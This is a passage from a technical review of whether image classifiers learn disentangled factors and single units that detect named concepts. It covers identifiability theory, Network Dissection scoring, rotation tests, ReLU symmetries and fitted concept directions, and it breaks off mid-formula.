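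The parts may have any number of dimensions and need not line up with single units. The rotated chair layer therefore counts as disentangled if the two subgroups are brightening and enlarging, because brightening changes only the position along one diagonal and enlarging changes only the position along the other.

| Definition | What carries a factor | The layer rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
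| Bengio and colleagues | A separate part, of unspecified kind | Undecided |
| Higgins and colleagues | An independent subspace, in any orientation | Disentangled |
| Eastwood and Williams | A single unit, for full marks | Disentanglement 0, completeness 0, error 0 |

The definition from Higgins and colleagues also rules out some separations that sound reasonable, such as representing a chair's rotation about each axis separately. Tipping a chair forwards by 90 degrees and then turning it to the left leaves it in a different orientation from doing the two in the opposite order. Because the order matters, the group of rotations in three dimensions doesn't split into one subgroup per axis. Under this definition, the chair's full orientation has to stay in one part of the representation, though that part can be separate from colour.

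A drawback of this definition is that it takes the split into subgroups as given. A layer with one part for position and another for colour is disentangled if position counts as a single factor, but not if horizontal and vertical position count as two. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural split, which an agent might discover by acting on things and watching what changes. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that this kind of interaction is necessary. Ordinary image classifiers learn from still photographs and can't interact with what they show.

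The definition is also an awkward fit for classification, because the transformations are meant to leave the object's identity unchanged. Moving or repainting a chair qualifies, but replacing it with a dog doesn't. The object's class, the one factor that an ImageNet network must extract, is therefore not among the factors that the transformations change.

Lindsey and Issa's factorisation score is closer to this definition than to Eastwood and Williams's, because it ignores how directions line up with units. Their results are therefore evidence that trained networks represent factors separately, but not that they do so in single units.

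### Why pictures alone can't settle the axes

Bengio and colleagues hoped that vast numbers of unlabelled examples would be enough to separate the factors, using clues such as their tendency to vary independently. The rotated layer shows what can go wrong. Suppose that L and S are independent and that each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1. Their joint density is

p(L, S) = (1/2π) exp(−(L² + S²)/2)

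It depends only on L² + S², and the rotation leaves that sum unchanged:

u1² + u2² = (L − S)²/2 + (L + S)²/2 = L² + S²

So u1 and u2 have exactly the same joint density as L and S, and are also independent of each other. If the pictures come from a process x = g(L, S), they also come from a process that takes u1 and u2, rotates them back and then applies g. The independent factors are lighting and size in the first process and two mixtures of them in the second. Both processes produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no one could tell them apart from unlabelled pictures, however many there were.

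Gaussians are a special case in which a plain rotation mixes the factors without changing their distribution. If L and S were spread evenly over a square, rotating by 45 degrees would turn the square into a diamond, changing the distribution. But Locatello and colleagues prove that, for two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, infinitely many one-to-one functions leave the distribution unchanged while mixing the factors completely, so that nearly everywhere each output depends on every input. One such function replaces each factor's value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotates the results, and converts them back by percentile.

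A representation that is disentangled for L and S is entangled for the mixtures, so a method given only images must fail on at least one of the two accounts. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentangling is impossible without inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. The theorem covers arbitrary processes, but the real world might have structure that a well-chosen bias could exploit.

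To see whether existing biases were good enough, they trained six kinds of VAE designed for disentangling, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds each, on seven data sets of simple images. All 12,600 models had the same convolutional design. They scored the models with six published measures of disentanglement, including one of Eastwood and Williams's.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed, so a bad setting with a lucky seed often beat a good setting with an unlucky one. The study found no way to recognise the lucky runs without labels. When the settings that had scored best on one data set and measure were rerun with a new seed, they did at least as well as randomly chosen settings 80.7% of the time. This fell to 54.9% when the data set and measure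 also changed at random.

Higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably mean that a later classifier needed fewer examples, although needing fewer examples is one of the main reasons for wanting disentangled representations. Locatello and colleagues urge caution about that finding because few of their models were well disentangled. The effect of the random seed is more relevant to image classifiers. If the seed matters as much for them, two networks with the same design and training data could differ in how well their units line up with the factors.

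### What extra information adds

A little extra information can distinguish L and S from their mixtures. Suppose each picture comes with the time of day, and that lighting has a variance of 4 at noon and 1 in the evening, while size always has a variance of 1. In the evening, the two accounts still can't be told apart. At noon, the values are more spread out along the lighting axis, which makes the mixtures correlated, with a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Only lighting and size are independent at both times.

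Independent component analysis (ICA), the study of when hidden factors can be recovered from data, has general results of this kind. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) describes several. The strongest result is that each factor can be recovered separately, up to a rescaling or bending of its own axis, when the factors are independent given some extra variable, such as time, and that variable affects them in sufficiently varied ways. This rules out rotations, so every entry of the recovered representation tracks one factor.

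Other results recover the factors only up to a linear map, which still allows the 45-degree rotation. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved one such result for contrastive learning in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. Contrastive learning trains a network to give matching inputs similar representations and other inputs different ones. A matching pair is typically two altered versions of one photograph. According to Reizinger and colleagues, the proof assumes that the factors lie on a sphere, that they are spread evenly over it, and that the two members of a pair lie close together.

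Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) show in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, with unlimited data and computing power, two models from the same family learn representations that differ only by a linear map. The result applies to a broad family of models that includes classifiers. In their experiments, larger models and data sets brought representations closer to this ideal. But the result only compares networks with each other, and both could be equally far from the true factors.

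### A theorem about classifiers

Reizinger and colleagues connect a classifier's representation to the factors. They model the factors' values as a unit vector z in d dimensions. Each class c has a central vector v(c), and the factor values of its images cluster around v(c) with density proportional to exp(κ v(c)·z). The number κ sets how tight the clusters are and is the same for every class. They assume that all classes are equally common, that the central vectors spread over all d dimensions, and that no two settings of the factors give the same image.

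The network turns an image into d values, f(x), and computes the score for class c as the weighted sum w(c)·f(x). Its training minimises cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. At that minimum, the network's log-odds between any two classes a and b must equal the true log-odds:

(w(a) − w(b))·f(x) = κ (v(a) − v(b))·z

The left side is a weighted sum of the network's values and the right side is a weighted sum of the factors. Each further class adds an equation. Once the classes differ in all d dimensions, solving the equations gives f(x) as a linear function of z. Every factor is then linearly decodable, even though the network was trained only on class labels.

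The proof needs at least d + 1 classes, where d is the number of factors. A network that only distinguishes chairs from stools would provide a single equation, which fixes one combination of factors and leaves the rest undetermined. ImageNet's 1,000 classes could fix up to 999 combinations.

An ordinary image classifier meets the assumptions only loosely. Training doesn't reach the exact minimum. Different factor values can give the same image, since a chair hidden behind a sofa looks the same whichever way it faces. The 1,000 kinds of object probably don't all vary by the same amount. Nobody knows how many factors photographs have, so nobody knows whether that number matches the 2,048 values that feed ResNet-50's class scores. Reizinger and colleagues also point out that an object's pose doesn't have the geometry they assume.

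A more basic limitation is that the theorem covers only factors that affect the odds between classes. If chairs, stools and sofas faced in every direction equally often, the viewpoint would carry no information about the class. All the central vectors would then have the same value in that dimension, which would violate the assumption that they spread over all d dimensions. The theorem therefore can't explain why networks keep information about factors that don't help predict the label. In real photographs, though, few factors are completely unrelated to the class.

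In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, with five dimensions and 100 classes, a linear map from the network's values explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. That share fell to 82.1% with twenty dimensions and to 65.5% with very tight clusters. Replacing the assumed distribution with a Gaussian barely changed it (99.6%).

Reizinger and colleagues also trained an 18-layer ResNet to classify simple images from several datasets, then linearly decoded factors other than category from the network. The table gives correlations between true and decoded values.

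| Images and factor | From the pixels | From the network |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes), size | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D, horizontal angle | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Cars 3D, vertical angle | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| MPI 3D (real photographs), vertical position | 0.44 | 0.71 |

These numbers are impressive, but they don't confirm the theorem. In dSprites every shape appears at every size and position, so size and position carry no information about the category, and the theorem makes no prediction about them. The comparison also lacks an untrained network, which matters because Hermann and Lampinen could decode several properties from networks with random weights. Reizinger and colleagues did include untrained networks when they tested ImageNet photographs. They could decode most of the properties human annotators had marked above chance from a trained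 ResNet-50, and could often decode brightness and darkness from the untrained ones.

Even a classifier that met every assumption would not need one factor per unit. Rotating the last hidden layer's values and the class weights in the same way leaves every score the same, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product. The labels alone therefore give no reason to prefer the unrotated layer.

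Other parts of a network do act on units individually. ReLU sets each unit's negative values to zero, so a layer that ends in a ReLU could not output the −1.41 in the chair table without shifting it first. This might make factors more likely to line up with units, but none of these theorems shows that it does. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested this directly by rotating a trained layer, as the next section describes.

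### Networks trained to disentangle

Engineers can also build the separation into training. Cheung and colleagues (2014) trained an autoencoder whose representation had one part for the class label and another for everything else, such as handwriting style, and penalised correlations between the two. Mathieu and colleagues (2016) trained their network on the principle that two pictures of the same object should share one part of the representation and may differ in the other. They also trained a second network to detect unrealistic images produced by combining parts of the representations of different pictures.

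Locatello and colleagues count both as methods that use some supervision, so their theorem doesn't apply to either. However, the separation is only between which digit is written and how it is written, so slant and thickness can still be mixed within the style part. A standard ImageNet classifier is trained without such a penalty, and any disentangling in it is a side effect of learning to classify objects.

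### Disentangled and interpretable

*Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) treats separability and interpretability as different properties of a representation, alongside informativeness. The chair pictures show how a representation can be separable without being interpretable. With Gaussian factors, u1 and u2 are statistically independent, but English has no word for "brighter and smaller". A network with one unit for each would separate the two factors but still be hard to describe.

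A concept can also be clear without being an independent factor. "Dog" is an example. Changing a photograph of a cat into one of a dog changes the ears, snout and fur together, and dogs appear with leads and lawns more often than cats do. Bengio and colleagues suggest that people have names for categories because the world comes in clusters, with few cases in between. If so, names mark these clusters, which need not line up with the factors that vary independently.

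A layer with one unit for dogs and another for grass would be easy to interpret, even though the two units would often be active together in photographs of parks. A search for units that match named concepts can find such a layer whether or not the layer has separated the independent factors underlying the images.

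## Single units as detectors of named concepts

Scene classifiers are a good place to look for units that match named concepts. People largely define a scene by the objects in it, so a bed detector would help a network recognise bedrooms, but the training data doesn't mark where the beds are. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on Places and the other on ImageNet, and found object-detecting units in both.

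They first checked that objects affect the Places network's classifications. They took correctly classified photographs in which people had outlined every object, and deleted the objects one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct category. They stopped when the network misclassified the picture. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom pictures, but the wall remained in only 28% and a window in 21%. The bookcase remained in 96% of the bookstore pictures.

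The researchers collected the pictures that activated each unit most strongly. They covered a small square of each picture, in about 5,000 positions, and recorded how much the unit's value changed. For units in the Places network's last pooled convolutional layer, the region that affected the unit's value was 72 pixels wide on average, although the network's design would allow a width of 195. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw the top 60 pictures for a unit, cropped to that region. They named the common theme, marked the pictures that didn't fit it, and placed the theme on a scale from simple colours and lines to whole scenes.

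In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the unit's pictures. Early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, and later layers had more for objects and scenes. The Places network had more object units than the ImageNet network, even though only the ImageNet network had learned from object labels. The ImageNet network had more units for object parts.

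The weakness of this method is that it uses only the pictures that activate each unit most strongly. If all 60 show lamps, the unit counts as a lamp detector, even if it does not respond to most of the other lamps in the collection. The method also needs several people for each unit, which is slow for a network with thousands of units.

### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Network Dissection replaces the workers with a comparison against labelled pixels. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections of labelled images into one, called Broden (for "broadly and densely labelled"), which has 1,197 concepts in six categories:

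| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words appear in more than one category. Most labels cover exact regions, but scene and texture labels cover whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

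Take unit 13 in the fifth convolutional layer (conv5) of an AlexNet trained on Places205. The method scores it in five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map. This needs no further training.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit's value exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values.
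4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. These pixels are the unit's mask, M.
5. For each concept c, compare the mask with the region L that carries the label c.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), added up over the images before dividing:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|

Here k is the unit, x is an image, and the vertical bars denote the number of pixels. Suppose that in one picture the unit's mask covers 600 pixels, a lamp covers 900, and 400 pixels belong to both. The union is 600 + 900 − 400 = 1,100 pixels, so the IoU for this picture alone is 400/1,100 ≈ 0.36. In a second picture, a lamp covers 500 pixels and the unit's mask is empty. This adds nothing to the intersection and 500 to the union, so the IoU for both pictures together falls to 400/1,600 = 0.25. Unlike the workers' ratings, the score goes down when a unit misses lamps.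 The sums leave out images that have no labels in the concept's category, because a missing lamp label there wouldn't mean the image has no lamp.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass for the same unit, they keep the one with the highest IoU. By this test, unit 13 detects lamps, unit 53 detects stairways and unit 138 detects heads. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts its units detect, so five lamp detectors count as one.

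The 0.5% in the second step is strict. Conv5 has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, so on average a unit exceeds its threshold at less than one position per image. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the percentage further, the method missed some objects. When they raised it, more units were labelled as detectors of colours, textures and other general concepts. For example, a unit that picked out paintings and another that picked out horses both matched "brown" best at the looser setting. The label "horse" therefore describes the unit's strongest responses, and its moderate responses may be to brown things in general.

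### How people rated the labels

To check the automatic labels, the MIT group again used the Places205 AlexNet. People had already written short descriptions of its units, and raters confirmed which descriptions were valid. For units with valid descriptions, new raters saw fifteen images with the most active patches highlighted, along with either the human description or the automatic label, and voted on whether it described most of the patches.

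| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a valid human description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| of these, colour or texture units | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| of these, object units | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Human descriptions accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Automatic labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

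The 71% at conv5 applies to 194 units, so raters accepted the automatic label for about 138 of the layer's 256 units. The comparison with 91% is somewhat unfair to the method, because the test excluded units without a successful human description, even if their automatic labels were good.

Automatic labels did best on objects and scenes. At conv5, raters accepted them for 75% of the object units but only 39% of the texture units, while they accepted human descriptions for 96% of the texture units. For scene units the automatic labels were slightly ahead, 86% to 81%, but there were only 21 such units, so the difference is one unit. Some disagreements are about wording. For one unit in conv4, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the automatic label was "crosswalk"; for another, people wrote "windows" and the automatic label was "chequered". It is hard to call either label wrong in such cases,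 which is a reason not to read too much into a single label.

### Which networks have more detectors

Zhou and colleagues ranked networks by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by DenseNet-161 (which feeds the outputs of earlier layers into many later ones), VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. The order of the architectures partly reflects size, since the last convolutional layer has 2,048 units in ResNet-152 and 256 in AlexNet. VGG-16 had the most unique detectors per unit.

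A direct test of size supports the same conclusion. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled conv5 to 768 units and trained the network on Places365. Its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than the standard AlexNet's, but it had many more unique detectors. Increasing conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few new concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts wouldn't help it recognise scenes.

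The training task also affects which concepts units detect. The group examined twelve self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as reordering the shuffled pieces of a picture. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video frame did have some detectors for people and cars, which make recognisable noises. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch to write captions had many object detectors. Bau and colleagues conclude that units come to represent the concepts a task requires. They also cite the colouring network mentioned earlier, though its grey input is enough to explain its lack of colour detectors.

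Detectors for objects and parts started to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, which is slightly more than one pass through Places205. The group found no general progression from texture detectors to object detectors, although individual units do change. Two responded to roads before they became detectors for cars and airplanes. When the group took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and retrained it on Places365, 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their concept and 117 changed, including one that switched from white dogs to waterfalls. Of those 117, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. This suggests that retraining often keeps much of the pattern a unit responds to but changes which objects best match it.

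The random seed, which mattered so much in Locatello and colleagues' experiments, seems to have little effect here on how well units line up with concepts. Three repeats of the Places205 AlexNet, each with different random starting weights, had similar numbers of detectors. However, three repeats are few, and similar numbers of detectors don't mean that the networks detect the same concepts. Leaving out dropout, a technique that sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, had a clearer effect, giving the network more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

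### Rotating a layer

None of this shows that single units are special. If nearly every direction in a layer's space matched some concept, the units would too, because each unit is one of those directions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had argued for roughly this view in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They studied AlexNet and a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a layer with values φ(x), they found the images that maximised one unit, and then the images that maximised φ(x)·v, a weighted sum of all the units with random weights v.

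In both networks, the top images for a random direction resembled one another as much as the top images for a single unit did. In the digit network, for example, one unit responded most strongly to digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction responded most strongly to digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole, and they doubted that networks separate different factors into different units.

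Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer, much like the 45-degree rotation of lighting and size in the previous section, but in 256 dimensions. In the Places205 AlexNet, conv5 has 256 values at each position, written f(x). They drew a random rotation Q, with every rotation equally likely, and scored the 256 entries of Qf(x) as if they were units. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, whereas it would have stayed about the same if most directions were as meaningful as the units. With partial rotations, from none up to the full Q, the number fell further the more they rotated. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and by more in the Places365 network, which had more detectors before rotation.

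As with lighting and size, the rotation removes no information, because the next layer can reverse it. Zhou and colleagues also checked that the layers above a rotated layer can still be trained. They took an AlexNet trained on Places365 to 50.3% accuracy, froze its lower layers, and retrained its three fully connected layers from random weights. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original representation and to 51.7% with the rotated one.

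So the claim that units are no more meaningful than random directions is wrong for this layer, at least when "meaningful" means matching a labelled concept. Looking at pictures can suggest otherwise, because the top few images out of thousands are all extreme in the same direction and are likely to resemble each other whatever the direction is. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the top patches of the best head detector after the rotation still looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole of Broden was lower than that of the original unit.

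The test doesn't show that units are the *best* directions. Each entry of Qf(x) mixes all 256 units, with weights around 1/√256, or 0.06. Suppose a layer carried every concept as an equal mixture of two independent units with the same variance. Each of those units would have a correlation of 0.71 with the concept, while a random direction would typically have one of about 0.06. Rotating this layer would also destroy most of its detectors, even though no concept has a unit to itself. The third premise of the argument, that separate carriers are single units, requires units to match concepts better than the best combinations do, as well as better than random ones. The next section describes evidence on that.

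The accuracy figures show that a classifier can work from a layer whose units don't line up with concepts, so the layers above don't need that alignment. But retraining the top layers can't show whether a network could learn equally good features without aligned units, because the lower layers had already learned their features with the units in their original positions.

### Why ReLU favours single units

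The previous section ended its discussion of rotation with a suspicion about ReLU, which acts on each unit individually. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, turn it into a theorem. They look for every invertible linear change A that can pass through the nonlinearity, meaning that some other linear change B has the same effect afterwards:

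ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x

If two units are swapped before ReLU, B can get the same result by swapping them after it. The same is true of doubling a unit, but generally not of a rotation. For example, ReLU turns the inputs (1, −1) and (1, −2) both into (1, 0), so any B must give the same result for both. If the 45-degree rotation from the previous section comes first, the inputs become (1.41, 0) and (2.12, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). These results differ, so no B can reproduce them.

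The theorem shows that the only changes that pass through ReLU are reorderings of units, positive rescalings of units, and combinations of the two. It also shows that if all of these changes map some finite set of directions onto itself, each direction in the set must lie along a unit's axis. Without a nonlinearity, every invertible change would pass through, and the layer's arithmetic would not distinguish the units from their mixtures.

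This also explains why retraining worked so well after the MIT group's rotation. The group applied the rotation after the nonlinearity, where the next layer can undo it. Godfrey and colleagues instead applied random rotations before ReLU in a small CNN and retrained the later layers. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they only reordered and rescaled the units.

If ReLU is why units match concepts, removing it should remove their advantage over random directions. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet, at the point where a skip connection adds a layer's input back to the output. An ordinary ResNet-50 applies ReLU after this addition, and the share of its units that passed as detectors fell with rotation, as in AlexNet. The share did not fall in a second ResNet-50, which they trained without that ReLU and which reached 76.1% accuracy.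 In a ConvNeXt, a 2022 design that also has no nonlinearity at this point, the share rose.

The rise is hard to explain. The theorem gives no reason for units to be worse than random mixtures, and Godfrey and colleagues call it surprising that the share also tended to rise inside the blocks that skip connections bypass. The networks without the ReLU also had far fewer detectors to begin with, so they don't simply represent the same concepts in other directions. Still, the result limits what one can conclude from AlexNet, because in some layers of newer networks, labelling individual units has no advantage over labelling random mixtures of them.

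Batch normalisation also seems to affect alignment. It rescales each unit's values, within each batch of training images, to a standard average and spread. Adding it to AlexNet raised accuracy on Places205 from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues guess that evening out the scales of the units makes it easy for training to rotate the layer. The theorem counts against this guess, because according to Godfrey and colleagues, batch normalisation adds only the freedom to rescale units separately, and a rotation before ReLU still doesn't pass through it. ResNets also use batch normalisation and have the most unique detectors of all, though they have many more units. The drop in AlexNet still has no convincing explanation.

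### Whether the overlaps are too low

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the numbers behind the labels unconvincing. Even the best units that Bau and colleagues present have an IoU of about 0.3, which he reads as a match of only 30%. He also notes that Bau and colleagues give no reason for setting the cut-off as low as 0.04, and that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass even this. He adds that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while as many as 37 units match "airplane".

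An IoU of 0.3 sounds poor partly because people expect the maximum to be 1. Here it usually isn't. Suppose that a unit's mask covers a fraction q of the pixels and the concept covers a larger fraction p. The overlap can't be larger than the mask, and the union can't be smaller than the concept, so

IoU ≤ q/p

The method fixes q at about 0.005. If lamps covered 2% of the pixels, a unit that fired only on lamps could reach an IoU of at most 0.005/0.02 = 0.25. The table gives this maximum for several concept sizes. The last column gives the share of the unit's mask that must lie on the concept for an IoU of exactly 0.04.

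| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask on the concept when IoU = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

(These figures assume that q is 0.5% in the images that count towards the score. It can differ somewhat, because the threshold comes from all of Broden and the score leaves out some images.)

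For a concept covering 2% of the pixels, an IoU of 0.16 would mean that 69% of the unit's mask lies on the concept. The score is low mainly because the mask is too small to cover more than a quarter of the concept's area, so reading the score as a 16% match would be misleading.

The same arithmetic supports Freiesleben's complaint about the cut-off, though. A unit that just passes as a detector for the same concept has only 19% of its mask, the area where it is most active, on that concept. This is still far better than chance, since a mask scattered at random would have 2% of its pixels on the concept, and its expected IoU could not exceed 0.005, an eighth of the cut-off. But saying that a unit responds to lamps about ten times as often as chance is a much weaker description than calling it a lamp detector. The rotation test also suggests that the cut-off is lenient, since random mixtures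 of units still produced a fifth as many unique detectors as the units themselves.

The ceiling also can't explain differences in score between units that detect the same concept. Bau and colleagues list the two best units for several concepts in networks trained on Places365 on the project's website. For trains, the top scores are 0.293 in ResNet-152, 0.145 in GoogLeNet and 0.126 in VGG-16. Trains cover the same pixels in all three cases, so the ceiling should be about the same, and the VGG-16 unit matches trains less well than the other two.

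Some concepts may lack a detector because they cover too few pixels, so the unmatched concepts are weaker evidence than they look. For a concept smaller than the unit's mask, the bound is p/q, so the concept must cover at least 0.02% of the pixels to reach 0.04. Broden includes concepts with as few as ten images. If ten images out of 20,000 showed a concept, and it filled a tenth of each, it would cover 0.005% of the pixels, and no unit could pass as its detector. *Network Dissection* states that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This supports the paper's comparisons between networks, but the number of units that count as detectors still depends on the cut-off.

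The 37 airplane units pose a different problem. Spreading a concept over many units lowers what Eastwood and Williams call completeness, but each of those units could still respond only to airplanes. It would matter more if they also responded to other things, as some units do. The MIT group show one GoogLeNet unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids.

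Freiesleben holds that a unit represents a concept only if two conditions are met: the unit is active when the concept is present, and removing it changes how the network handles the concept. Network Dissection measures overlap, so it tests only the first condition. The MIT group took up the second in a follow-up published in 2020.

### What the count leaves out

Zhou and colleagues list five ways their method can give misleading results. A unit may detect something that Broden has no label for. It may detect something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and then score too low on "chair" to count. A group of units may represent a concept together, which the method can't find because it scores units one at a time. A unit's strongest response may come from a spot slightly off the centre of its receptive field, so the enlarged map misses the object by a few pixels. Finally,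 counting unique detectors may favour large networks.

The first four all make the method miss or underrate units, so a low count is poor evidence that a layer has few interpretable units. A high count may include many loose matches because the cut-off is lenient. The numbers are safest to use for comparing layers of the same size, as in the rotation test, where the layer has 256 dimensions before and after rotation.

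Some of these gaps come from relying on a fixed list of labelled regions, and newer methods find labels elsewhere. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) use a hierarchy of concepts drawn from Wikipedia. They retrained an InceptionV3, a successor to GoogLeNet, on ten kinds of scene and examined the 64 units of a fully connected layer near the output. For each unit, they collected the images that activated it at 80% or more of its maximum and those that activated it at 20% or less. A program then searched the hierarchy for a description that fits the objects in the first set but not those in the second. A description's score is the share of these images that it sorts correctly.

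The researchers tested each label on new pictures from a Google image search. Of the 64 units, 32 were activated by at least 80% of the pictures found with their label. For 29 of those, a statistical test on further pictures confirmed that the unit responded more strongly to pictures for its own label than to pictures for other labels. Because the new pictures come from outside the collection that produced the label, a description that fitted the original images by accident should fail.

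Responding more strongly to one thing than to others is still a modest standard. The "crosswalk" unit met it clearly, with a median value of 3.20 for pictures of crosswalks and 0 for other pictures. The "fence" unit also met it, but its medians were 3.07 and 1.61, so it was quite active for things other than fences. Because a fully connected unit has no activation map, the method also can't show which part of a picture the unit responds to. The labels include "toilet", "bidet" and "toilet tissue", and one of the ten scenes was the bathroom. Pictures of toilets usually show bathrooms, so a unit that responds to tiled walls could be labeled "toilet". Six of the 32 units are labeled "snowy mountain", another of the ten scenes, and these may reflect the network's answer more than an intermediate step.

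## Units with several meanings, and concepts spread over many units

The label "lamp" would describe a unit perfectly if the unit responded to every lamp and to nothing else. Most units miss many examples of their concept and also respond to other things. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) suggest that this is to be expected because a layer usually has far fewer units than there are things to tell apart in photographs. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 units, while Broden alone has 1,197 concepts.

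### Fitting a combination of units to a concept

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether a weighted combination of units matches a concept better than the best single unit does. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the 682 Broden concepts that have outlined regions. As in Network Dissection, they marked the places where each unit exceeds its top-0.5% threshold. They then learned a weight w(k) for every unit k, and counted a pixel as part of the concept if

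Σ w(k) · m(k) > 0

where m(k) is 1 if unit k is above its threshold at that pixel and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 0.9 for a unit that detects muzzles, 0.5 for one that detects fur and −0.8 for one that detects wheels. A pixel with muzzle and fur scores 1.4 and counts as dog, while a pixel with fur and a wheel scores −0.3 and doesn't. Setting every weight but one to zero gives the single-unit method, so the two approaches are easy to compare.

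On images not used for fitting, the combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in conv5. Most of the exceptions had fewer than 100 example images or covered less than 1% of the picture. The average gain was two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in self-supervised ones. In conv5, performance peaked with about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

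Part of this gain probably comes from the threshold, which keeps a single unit's mask too small to score well on large concepts. Combining units also combines their masks, so the resulting mask can be larger. Colours cover large areas, which may be why they need so many units.

Fong and Vedaldi's other test avoids the problem. The task is only to detect whether the concept appears somewhere in the image, using the average of each unit's activation map with no threshold. The combination again did at least as well as the best unit for 88.1% of concepts in conv5. For most kinds of concept, accuracy levelled off by about 50 units.

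*Net2Vec* concludes that most concepts require several units, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. A fitted decoder uses anything that helps, so a decoder for dogs may give a positive weight to a grass unit because dogs are often on lawns. But the result still counts against the argument's third premise, that the separate carriers are single units. The rotation test showed that units match concepts better than random mixtures do, and *Net2Vec* shows that fitted mixtures usually match them better still.

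The single-unit labels are still informative. For about 82% of concepts in conv5, the units with higher IoU scores tended to receive larger positive weights. But even the best unit for a concept often doesn't reach its threshold on a picture that contains the concept, so its IoU for that picture is zero.

The weights for a concept form a vector, so the similarity between a network's representations of two concepts can also be measured. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In conv5 the nearest concept to "dog" is "cat", at 0.81. Fong and Vedaldi also report that "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" is nearer to "sky" than to any other of the 682 concepts. That ranking is striking, but the similarity is only 0.17. Among 682 random directions in 256 dimensions, the nearest to any given vector would typically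 have a similarity of about 0.2.

### Directions that users define by example

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, also fit directions to concepts, but they let the user choose the concept. To define "striped", the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. A program records a layer's values for both sets and trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. Sometimes 30 pictures of a concept were enough.

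A CAV alone shows that the layer's values differ between the two sets of pictures. To find out whether the difference matters for a class such as "zebra", Kim and colleagues compute

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

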